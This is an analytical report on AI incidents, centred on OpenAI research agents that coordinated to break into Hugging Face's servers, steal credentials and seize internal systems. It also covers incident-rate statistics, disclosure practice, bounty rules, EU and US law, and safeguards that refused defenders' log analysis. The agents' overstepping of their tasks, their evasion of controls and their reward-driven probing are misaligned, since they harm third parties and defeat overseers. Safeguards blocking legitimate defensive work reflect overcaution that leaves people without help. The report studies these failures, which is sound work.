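The agent's lack of malice does not change this. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously, but it still broke in.

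An intent-based definition should therefore treat an attack as intentional if a person or machine chooses actions in order to get past a control without the control owner's permission. It should not require malice or a human order. The definition has to include permission because penetration testers also try to get past controls, but are allowed to. The permission condition also helps classify the actions of ordinary agents, whose users often want them to find shortcuts. An agent that fetches a file from a second website because the first is down is not attacking anyone, but one that looks for another route after a firewall blocks its request is at least close to doing so.

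The rival definition, from Qi and colleagues, is based on what needs protection and fits most of the case more easily. OpenAI's system harmed the outside world, which is a safety failure, and outsiders harmed Hugging Face's system, which is a security failure. The only difficulty is that Qi and colleagues describe the outsiders as malicious, and the outsiders in this case were not.

The argument for calling the whole incident a safety failure is that the model's behaviour caused it, and only the developer can retrain the model. OpenAI found that its research model had sometimes been rewarded in training for tasks it completed by probing parts of the system it was not supposed to touch, and that such probing became more common as training went on. Stronger defences at Hugging Face would not have removed that tendency, and the agents might have broken in somewhere else. OpenAI's *The Hugging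 Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the actions as misaligned with the tasks OpenAI had set.

People who call the break-in a security failure can reply that a victim cannot wait for anyone to examine a model's training. Hugging Face had to find the intruder, close the way in and replace its credentials before it knew which model was involved or who was running it. The intruder's speed and autonomy were new, but it used known methods. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* points out that the most useful lessons are old ones, such as isolating whatever runs code and watching how machines use their credentials.

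OpenAI concluded that the break-in was a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as intended) as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. The most accurate description includes both and says whose failure was of which kind. The break-in was a safety failure of OpenAI's system, because nobody had attacked its agents, and a security failure of Hugging Face's system, because the agents attacked its servers. OpenAI also had a security failure, because its agents took over internal systems that it had tried to protect from them. Calling the incident "both" without these details could let the developer blame weak defences and the victim's suppliers blame a strange model.

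### Seven hundred agents or one breach

The share of agents that joined the attack depends on which agents one counts. OpenAI launched tens of thousands. If the total was between 20,000 and 100,000, the 700 attackers made up 0.7% to 3.5% of it. The attackers were about 58% of the 1,200 agents that used the message board. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined.

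The first figure is the most useful to a researcher studying how often the model initiates harmful behavior. The last is more useful to a security team because it shows what happened once agents could communicate. Only about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack before one of them confirmed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. Participation then rose rapidly. The agents' failures were not independent, just as failures among 4,000 robotaxis with the same vulnerability would not be, and tests of isolated agents could not have predicted the result. These percentages are of little use to Hugging Face, which suffered one breach and would still have suffered one if 70 agents had joined instead of 700.

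Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure shows how poorly an incident rate can reflect the experience of the people harmed. The company reviewed about 141,000 evaluation runs and reported three cases, or about 0.002%, in which its models had reached real organisations' systems during misconfigured tests. Some of the organisations had not noticed. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September, which would raise the rate to nearly 0.003% if it came from the same set of runs.

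These figures are cases per run, which may differ from the share of runs that went wrong because many runs can contribute to one case, as 700 did at Hugging Face. Three cases are also too few for a precise estimate. If cases occur independently and the review found them all, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 230,000 runs to one in 16,000.

Even so, the rate is useful to Anthropic. At the same rate, another million runs would produce about 21 cases, which is a strong reason to make changes. The rate would be more useful if it covered only runs in which a model could have reached the outside world. If only 1,000 of the 141,000 runs allowed that, three cases would mean a rate of 0.3% among them, and most of the apparent safety would come from containment rather than from the models' behaviour. An organisation that a model has broken into needs to know that it happened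 and what the model touched. For other organisations, the number of breaches each year across all developers would be a better guide than the number per run, because developers can lower the per-run figure by running more harmless tests.

The UK's AI Security Institute has reported much higher rates from its own tests. In one set of 122 runs testing cyber abilities, it found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Counting affected runs gives a rate of about 8%, while counting actions gives about 16 per 100 runs, which sounds twice as bad. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI has said the institute's incident was separate from the one at Hugging Face.

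In September 2026 the institute published results from a simulation that put no real organisation at risk. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with the company's cyber filters switched off, attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test or review | What counts as an event | Rate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | An agent joins the attack on Hugging Face | About 0.7–3.5% of agents launched | Real victim; filters off; many impossible tasks; agents could communicate |
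| Anthropic's review | Models reach a real organisation's systems | About 0.002 cases per 100 runs | Real victims; wrongly configured tests among a large number of past runs |
| AI Security Institute, 122 runs | Any action the testers had not sanctioned | 8% of runs | Cyber testing; events need not involve a breach |
| AI Security Institute, simulation | An attack on a target outside the task | 29.2% for Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated victims; filters off for Astra |

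Astra's rate is about 14,000 times Anthropic's, but this does not show that OpenAI's models are more dangerous. A simulation can give every run an opportunity to attack, whereas Anthropic counted only cases in which a model reached a real organisation. Unsanctioned actions can also be trivial, unlike breaches. The most informative comparison is between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, because both figures come from the same simulation. Astra, the newer model, attacked more than four times as often, which is a reason for concern.

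None of the OpenAI rates shows how a model would behave in the products customers use. In preliminary experiments after the break-in, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise its surroundings could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software of the company's products. That is somewhat reassuring for customers, but those protections would not have helped Hugging Face, because research models run without them. People outside a company need to know the rate for the most dangerous configuration the company runs anywhere, including in its own laboratory.

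### Tests that create exposure

OpenAI's agents could do so much damage partly because of how OpenAI was testing them. The company had removed their filters and given some of them far more time to think than customers' agents get, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join the message board. Developers have good reason to test this way, because a model with its filters on may seem harmless until somebody finds a jailbreak, and the developer would then not know what it could do. But such a test needs stronger containment than the finished product, and the research environment had less monitoring.

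Testing AI models also creates targets for them to attack. The agents targeted Hugging Face because it hosts material that developers use to evaluate models. The program they took over at Modal was a copy of another cybersecurity benchmark that its owner had left open to the public. Benchmark publishers have traditionally worried that models might see the answers during training. They now also have to consider that a model might break in to get the answers and could harm whoever stores them.

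Outside evaluators create another security risk because their work requires access that an attacker would also value. After the break-in, METR called for independent investigations of such incidents, including the training that led to them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that investigators would need deep access and that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. Anyone who stole an investigator's account or bribed its owner would have the same access for as long as it lasted.

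For their investigation, Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 records of agents' reasoning and actions, most with small gaps. The records included working attacks and stolen credentials. The researchers also used a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its cyber filters. Either the records or the unfiltered model would have been dangerous in a criminal's hands. OpenAI reduced the risk by keeping the work on its premises and not giving the researchers direct access to its infrastructure. It had also blocked access to the research model that had done most of the damage, so the researchers could not query it.

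Other limits had less to do with security. OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, agreed the questions, and could remove any non-public information. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the investigation concentrated on the week of the attack. It did not cover the warnings missed in May, the later damage to OpenAI's own systems, or the quality of OpenAI's response. The evidence about how the agents behaved is therefore partly independent, while the account of what OpenAI's staff knew and did comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where noted, none of the removed information was important to their conclusions. They also disclose that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions about the text.

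They had another problem that better access would not have solved. The records were so long that they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. The same model had taken part in the attack, so they could not rule out that it had misled them. They did not catch it lying, but it sometimes described malicious actions too charitably.

One reader who commented on the investigation wanted companies to give a neutral body the kind of access and editorial independence that American transport accident investigators have, by law if necessary. Security is a fair reason to refuse part of this, such as letting investigators take records home, but a poor reason to let the company choose which weeks they may study. A developer can keep every document in a guarded room, issue accounts that expire, and log everything investigators open, while still letting them ask any question and publish the answer once the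 vulnerabilities are fixed.

### Safeguards that refused the defenders

To find out what the intruder had done, Hugging Face had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions. It first gave the log to leading commercial models, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a model whose weights are public, on its own computers. It reports that the analysis then took hours rather than days, but does not say how long the refusals had delayed the work.

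Wijk and colleagues met the same obstacle at first, even though OpenAI had invited them. They describe the removal of the filters as crucial to their work. On this evidence, safeguards blocked help for people trying to understand an attack.

Many security specialists regard the refusals as the most important part of the incident. SANS's *SEC536*, a page from a cybersecurity training organisation, concentrates on them rather than on the mechanics of the attack, and *When guardrails go wrong* argues that excessive safeguards got in the way of the defence. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* had already described how vetting schemes and filters meant to stop criminals were also hindering people who defend networks or look for weaknesses legitimately.

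In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, partly because of a report that users could get round their safeguards. Dozens of prominent security specialists warned that the controls could weaken American defences, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said the controls set a precedent that American models could not do defensive research. By October, *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* (Booth, 2026) was describing a clash between the AI safety and cybersecurity communities over how to control AI and who should decide whether it is safe.

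The break-in gives each side some support. The defenders faced safeguards on commercial models. Attackers can avoid these by using the same public models as Hugging Face did, so refusals may burden defenders more than criminals. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running without filters, and Wijk and colleagues think filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Hugging Face says its experience is no argument against safeguards on commercial models, and recommends that organisations choose in advance a capable model they can run themselves. That is sensible advice for a company with its own AI specialists and powerful computers, but a small hospital is unlikely to have either.

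Better filters alone can't resolve the dispute. Some chatbot benchmarks measure wrongful refusals by pairing harmful requests with harmless ones, but here the intruder and the defender may submit identical text, because the log of an intrusion contains the intruder's code. The provider has to know who is asking, and checking takes time that a victim may not have. The agents took less than 13 hours to get from their first command on a Hugging Face server to administrator rights over several groups of machines. Providers would therefore have to approve defenders before an attack begins, and they could test the approval process by occasionally sending an old attack log through it to see whether the model answers.

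## How failures are recorded, and who answers for them

The Hugging Face break-in is unusually well documented because both companies investigated it and published long accounts. Most failures of AI systems are recorded only in a news story, a database entry or a private email to the developer. The OECD has designed a standard report for governments, companies and the public to use. The report was designed mainly with harm in mind, and security specialists have objected that it leaves out information they need to prevent future attacks.

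### What the OECD framework records

Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, started with 88 criteria from four existing schemes, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the schemes and added 19 others. Only seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, supporting material, details of the person reporting, the AI system's connection with the incident, the severity and the type of harm. The optional criteria include the system's name, the country, the number of deaths or injuries, and who was affected, so a valid report can leave out who was harmed.

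The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. This includes harm to health, property, communities or the environment, violations of rights, and disruption of critical infrastructure. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a hazard. Neither definition requires an attacker. The Replit deletion was an incident, while EchoLeak would probably count as a hazard because it has no known victims.

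The framework standardises the contents of a report but leaves governments to decide how reporting works. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) identifies some of the choices they face, such as whether reporting is compulsory, whether it can be anonymous and what happens after a report arrives. These choices affect who comes forward. An employee who fears dismissal is unlikely to use a system that requires their email address and their employer's name.

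### What security teams would need

*Safety and security are not the same*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that the framework lacks information security teams need. It contrasts harm with and without an attacker:

| Nobody attacked the system | Somebody attacked or manipulated it |
|---|---|
| A traffic camera in the UK misread the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, and officials fined an unrelated person | Fraudsters in China allegedly used AI face-swapping to get past facial recognition |
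| Amazon's assistant Alexa recommended a dangerous TikTok challenge to a ten-year-old girl | A hate campaign allegedly caused Google to show antisemitic images to people searching for "Jewish baby strollers" |
| A Character.ai chatbot allegedly influenced a teenager towards suicide | Fraudulent prompts allegedly made an AI trading agent send 55.5 units of the cryptocurrency ether to an outsider |

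The OECD criteria cover most of what a regulator would first want to know about the failures on the left. For the failures on the right, security teams also need to know how easily someone could repeat the attack, how many people know the method and which other products share the weakness. The post gives the example of people who alter their faces so that a home security camera doesn't detect them. The danger to other households depends on how hard the alteration is, how widely the method has spread and how many cameras contain the same component.

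The OECD criteria let a person reporting an attack select "intentional misuse" or describe the steps that reproduce the incident. But Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mind the Gap* that none of the 29 fields concerns the attacker or the attacker's ability to exploit a weakness. Steps that reproduce a misread number plate help engineers find the fault, but steps that reproduce the hijacking of the trading agent would be instructions for robbing somebody else. The standard report has no separate rules on who may read them.

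The post proposes two remedies. The OECD could add fields to the framework that apply only to security incidents, such as a classification of the vulnerability. Alternatively, organisations that use the framework could flag security incidents and handle them in a parallel process, with a clear route for moving cases between the two processes.

Extra fields would keep all incidents in one collection, which makes them easier to count, but the details would still need restricted access. A parallel process would restrict access more naturally, but somebody would have to recognise that an incident concerns security, and the misread shirt shows how hard that can be. The camera's mistake was an accident, but anyone who heard about it could print an enemy's number plate on a shirt and walk past the same camera. A clerk who filed the case as an accident would have no reason to consult a security specialist.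 How cases pass between the two processes therefore matters more than which one is chosen, and a shared case number would let both teams work on the same event without publishing the method.

### When publicity helps and when it harms

People harmed by a safety failure usually gain from early disclosure. A parent who hears about the Alexa recommendation can immediately start supervising a child's use of the device, and publicity doesn't make the device more likely to repeat the mistake. But publishing a security vulnerability before it is fixed can create new victims, because attackers learn about it too.

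Whether publishing a flaw reduces harm depends on how many attackers already know about it. Suppose an office assistant has a flaw that will take ten weeks to fix. One gang knows about it and harms 20 customers a week, so if the developer stays silent there will be 200 victims. If the developer publishes the flaw immediately, half the customers switch the assistant off, and the gang harms only ten a week. But four more gangs learn the method and each harm ten a week too, for a total of 500 victims. If all five gangs had known about the flaw from the start, silence would have led to 1,000 victims and publication to 500. Security teams follow the same reasoning when they publicise weaknesses that attackers already know and keep the others secret until there is a fix. However, the developer can rarely be sure how many attackers know.

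Unlike other customers, those whose data has already been stolen need to know immediately, so that they can change passwords or watch their bank accounts. They don't need to know how the attacker got in. The need to keep the method secret is therefore a poor reason to hide the breach, since a developer can tell these customers about the theft on the first day and withhold the method until the flaw is fixed.

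### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

Software companies and security researchers manage the conflict over publicity through coordinated disclosure. It usually works like this:

1. A researcher who finds a vulnerability reports it privately to the vendor, with enough detail to reproduce it.
2. The vendor confirms the flaw and reserves an identifier in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue.
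3. They agree on a publication date, often 90 days after the report, and the vendor works on a fix.
4. The vendor distributes the fix, or tells customers how to protect themselves without one.
5. The vendor and the researcher publish the details, and other companies check whether their products have the same flaw.

If the vendor does nothing, the researcher can publish anyway, which gives the vendor a reason to hurry. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) measures the time between reserving an identifier and publishing the entry, when the vendor knows about the flaw and the public does not. This measure understates the full delay because the researcher may have found the flaw long before the vendor accepted the report.

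This procedure works best when the vendor can repair the flaw, but Bieringer and colleagues argue that AI vendors often can't. A developer can block the exact wording of a prompt injection and remain vulnerable to a paraphrase. After 90 days, the researcher has to choose between publishing an attack that still works and keeping it secret indefinitely. Many attacks also work on several developers' models, so a researcher who warns only one leaves the others' customers exposed, while warning all of them makes a leak more likely.

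It can also be hard to verify an AI vulnerability or decide who should fix it. The developer may refuse to share the model and its training data because they are trade secrets. The fault may come from polluted data, a reused model or the code around the model, and each team may assume that another is responsible. The severity of a vulnerability also depends on how the system is used. An attacker who can make a vision system confuse red with green causes a nuisance if the system sorts apples at a supermarket checkout, but could kill people if it reads traffic lights.

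Bieringer and colleagues propose that organisations collect harmful inputs and release them in batches called disclosure datasets. Developers could use each batch to strengthen their models, and would have time before its release to limit access or add other protections. Where a model must stay secret, researchers could demonstrate the cause of an incident on a public one. For example, if a particular string makes a private model repeat its training data, they could show the same effect on an open model, and other developers could then test their own. This only works if the researchers have identified the cause correctly. Attackers can also read the published batches, so developers would need to see them first.

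*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) calls for a similar procedure for flaws that involve no attacker, because there is currently no established way to report them. Under such a procedure, a doctor who noticed that a diagnostic model often missed tumours in one group of patients could report it and expect an answer. Keeping the 90 days of silence would make less sense, since patients would go on being misdiagnosed and there would be no attacker to keep the details from.

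AI is also straining the procedure for disclosing flaws in conventional software. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes models that find exploitable flaws with unprecedented speed, while software companies still have decades of old mistakes to repair. In a CyberScoop podcast, Gal Elbaz of the security firm Oligo discusses MITRE's admission that it can no longer keep up with reports to the CVE programme, which it runs. If a second researcher with the same AI tool can find a flaw within days, keeping it secret for 90 days protects customers much less than it used to.

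### Counting incidents and counting vulnerabilities

| | Incident database | Vulnerability database |
|---|---|---|
| What one entry represents | An event that harmed someone or nearly did | A weakness in a product, whether or not anyone has exploited it |
| Example | AI Incident Database | CVE |
| Where entries come from | Mostly news stories and research papers | Vendors and security researchers |
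| What can raise the count without more harm | More press coverage | More people or AI tools looking for flaws |
| What it misses | Harm that nobody noticed or reported | Undiscovered flaws, and most harm that involves no attacker |

Bieringer and colleagues report that on 25 June 2025, the OECD's incident monitor had more than 4,500 entries and the AI Incident Database had more than 1,000. Huntr, a platform that pays people for finding flaws in AI software, had more than 1,500. The OECD's monitor has the most entries partly because it gathers incidents and hazards automatically from the news, while editors review each entry in the AI Incident Database. Of the nine collections the researchers compared, only three accepted direct submissions, and only one, with 32 entries, used anonymous reports.

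None of these totals can be turned into a failure rate, because nobody knows how often people used the systems without trouble. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, linked 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, up to December 2024, to companies whose policies they studied. About a fifth of the references to companies were to OpenAI. This might mean its models fail more often, but it could equally reflect ChatGPT's large number of users and the attention journalists pay to it.

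A vulnerability count has the same defect and can also mislead about progress. A company that hires more testers may record 50 vulnerabilities in a year and fix them all, while a careless competitor records none. The careful company's products would look worse in the database even though they were safer. Neither kind of entry indicates the number of victims, since a vulnerability may have none and a single incident can affect thousands of people.

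The breakdown by type of harm is more informative. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents Piao and colleagues studied, system failures and limitations 25%, misinformation 15% and breaches of privacy 11%. These categories do not cleanly separate attacks from accidents, because a chatbot's disclosure of private details would count as a breach of privacy whether it happened by mistake or because somebody tricked the chatbot. The categories also do not show who was harmed. The OECD could improve its own data with little effort by requiring reports to state whether anyone attacked the system and who was harmed, and allowing "unknown" as an answer to both.

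### What developers will pay to hear about

Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities. Piao and colleagues read the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public channel for such reports. Only 48 vendors mentioned AI-related flaws. The table shows how many policies explicitly included or excluded some common types of these flaws, as of August 2025.

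| Type of report | Included | Excluded | Who is mainly at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | Users, deployers and people in the data |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 | The developer |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | Users and deployers |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | Users and third parties |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | Third parties, sometimes the user |
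| False statements | 1 | 6 | Users |

The major developers differed in which reports they accepted and paid for. OpenAI excluded problems with a model's behaviour from its bounty because, it said, they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", and it directed people to a separate, unpaid channel. Google also had a separate channel for abuse of its AI features, but offered rewards there. It rejected ordinary jailbreaks because they affected only the user's own session and might be impossible to prevent completely. Anthropic invited reports about the safety of its models and extended its bounty to cover ways of bypassing their safeguards.

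Microsoft's published severity scale for AI flaws covered inputs that reliably make a model produce a highly unexpected output. Meta excluded problems that researchers could not consistently reproduce. Amazon treated some false statements as a responsible-use issue with no clear effect on security. These rules may have changed since, as more than 15 vendors revised theirs in the first eight months of 2025. A researcher should check the current version before testing, especially because only 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, and 18% of the others, offered some protection from legal action.

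Bounties almost always cover theft of a model, but almost never cover false statements, which mislead users. The reason may be that bounties work for specific flaws that a researcher can demonstrate and an engineer can repair, with both able to agree when the work is finished, rather than that developers care only about harm to themselves. Anyone can get a chatbot to say something false, and paying for each example would be very expensive without making the model more accurate. Piao and colleagues add that nobody expects the maker of a spell checker to stop it correcting the grammar of abusive messages.

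That explanation justifies excluding single bad answers, but not patterns of them. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards against self-harm could weaken after several hundred messages. If a researcher demonstrated this in a chatbot, others could reproduce the finding, and the developer could measure whether a new version had improved. A company could reward such reports outside its security programme and judge them by how many users the failure affects. Without a bounty, a researcher can still send the finding to a developer's safety team, but has less reason to spend weeks producing it.

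### One death under European law

Suppose a city's ambulance service uses AI software to rank emergency calls by urgency. On 10 January 2028, the software ranks a man with chest pain last, and he dies before an ambulance arrives. Two days later, the service notices the ranking and tells the company that makes the software. On 15 January, the company's engineers discover that an outsider exploited a flaw in the software to push calls down the queue.

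The EU's AI Act classifies software that ranks emergency calls as high-risk. Article 73 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces product safety rules. As passed in 2024, the Act allows 15 days in most cases, 10 for a death, and 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The company therefore has until 22 January to report. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

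Discovering the attacker triggers a second set of deadlines under the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. The company must send an early warning within 24 hours, by 16 January, and a fuller notification within 72 hours, by 18 January. Both go to a national computer security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. If the fix is ready on 25 January, the final report is due by 8 February.

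Neither law requires anyone to tell the family of the man who died because of the attack. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the company must inform affected users of the product, but the user here is the ambulance service. If the attacker had also copied callers' details and the theft put those callers at high risk, data protection law would require the service to tell them, so they would have a clearer right to hear about the attack than the man's family.

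The two reports could also describe the same death differently. Bieringer and colleagues note that the AI Act defines reportable incidents by their harm rather than by how an attack worked. The market surveillance authority might record a fatal ranking error while the security team records an exploited flaw, and neither would have a full account unless they shared information. The post on the OECD's site warned about this same gap between processes. The European Commission wants its reporting to fit the OECD's framework, which would help officials compare harm across countries but would not help them link these two reports.

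The example is set in 2028 because the reporting duty before then is unclear. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, took effect in July 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the law postpones the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The duty to report serious incidents is in a different chapter and has applied since 2 August 2026. But the European Union's *Article 113*, which sets the dates, also postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. If the man had died in October 2026, the company could have argued that its software was not yet legally high-risk, so it had nothing to report. A regulator could have replied that lawmakers left the reporting duty in force on purpose.

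The Commission has done little to settle such questions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that the Commission missed its August 2025 deadline for guidance on serious incidents, issued a draft that September and had still not published the final version. Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendment also makes that office the sole supervisor of systems that developers build on their own general-purpose models. If the maker of the ambulance software had built it on its own general-purpose model, its report could therefore go to the AI Office instead of a national authority.

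### California's single category

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts safety and security failures in one category, the "critical safety incident", but only for developers of the largest models. The category covers theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, and loss of control of a model, when any of these results in death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Developers must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

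With a single category, nobody has to decide within hours whether an attacker was involved. But the thresholds are so high that most failures fall outside it. A thief could copy a model's weights without triggering a report if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it could qualify only because of how the agents evaded OpenAI's controls. Members of the public can also submit reports, but the law does not require developers to notify the people harmed, and it exempts the reports from public records requests.

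### Who pays

US liability law treats safety and security failures less evenly than SB 53 does because, as Qi and colleagues argue, a user who deliberately bypasses the guardrails may break the causal link to the developer. They also cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who considers it unclear what reasonable care would mean for the security of an AI system in use.

Victims can reply that developers should guard against attacks they can foresee. In negligence cases, US courts have long held that a third person's crime does not always excuse the defendant. A landlord who ignores a broken front door after several burglaries may be liable for the next one, because the risk of burglary was the reason to repair the door. Jailbreaks are at least as predictable as burglaries. It is harder to say how much protection a developer owes when no known defence works completely.

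Security tests could help a court decide whether a developer should answer for a successful attack. In FAR.AI's tests, a $58 jailbreak search broke one model but failed against two competitors. The developer of that model could hardly claim that such an attack was unforeseeable, or that nobody knew how to make one more expensive. A developer whose model had resisted skilled attackers for months before one succeeded would have a much better defence. The case against a developer is also weaker when the attacker and the victim are the same person, as OpenAI claims they were in *Raine*.

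The EU has gone further than US courts. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer's liability for a defective product is not reduced when a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage, though it can be reduced if the victim was at fault. The dead man's family could therefore claim against the software company without finding the attacker. They would still have to show that the software was defective, and the company might answer that no program is free of vulnerabilities. The Cyber Resilience Act reports would be valuable evidence on whether the software was defective, if the family could obtain them.

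Whether the family is paid may depend on the company's insurance, and insurers usually sell cover for attacks and for mistakes separately. Cyber policies typically pay for investigating a break-in, restoring data and notifying customers. Some insurers have clarified that this includes attacks involving AI, including Coalition, which in 2024 extended its definition of a security failure to cover those caused by AI. Claims over a product's own mistakes usually fall under liability policies, and insurers have become more cautious about covering AI under these. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. Since 2025, however, some specialist insurers at Lloyd's of London have offered cover for losses caused by chatbot errors.

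Insurance may not cover a death caused by an attack, because cyber policies often exclude bodily injury and general liability policies may exclude cyberattacks, AI or both. A hospital or ambulance service that buys AI software should therefore ask whether the supplier's insurance would cover a patient's death if the software made a mistake, and whether it would still do so if someone had tampered with the software.
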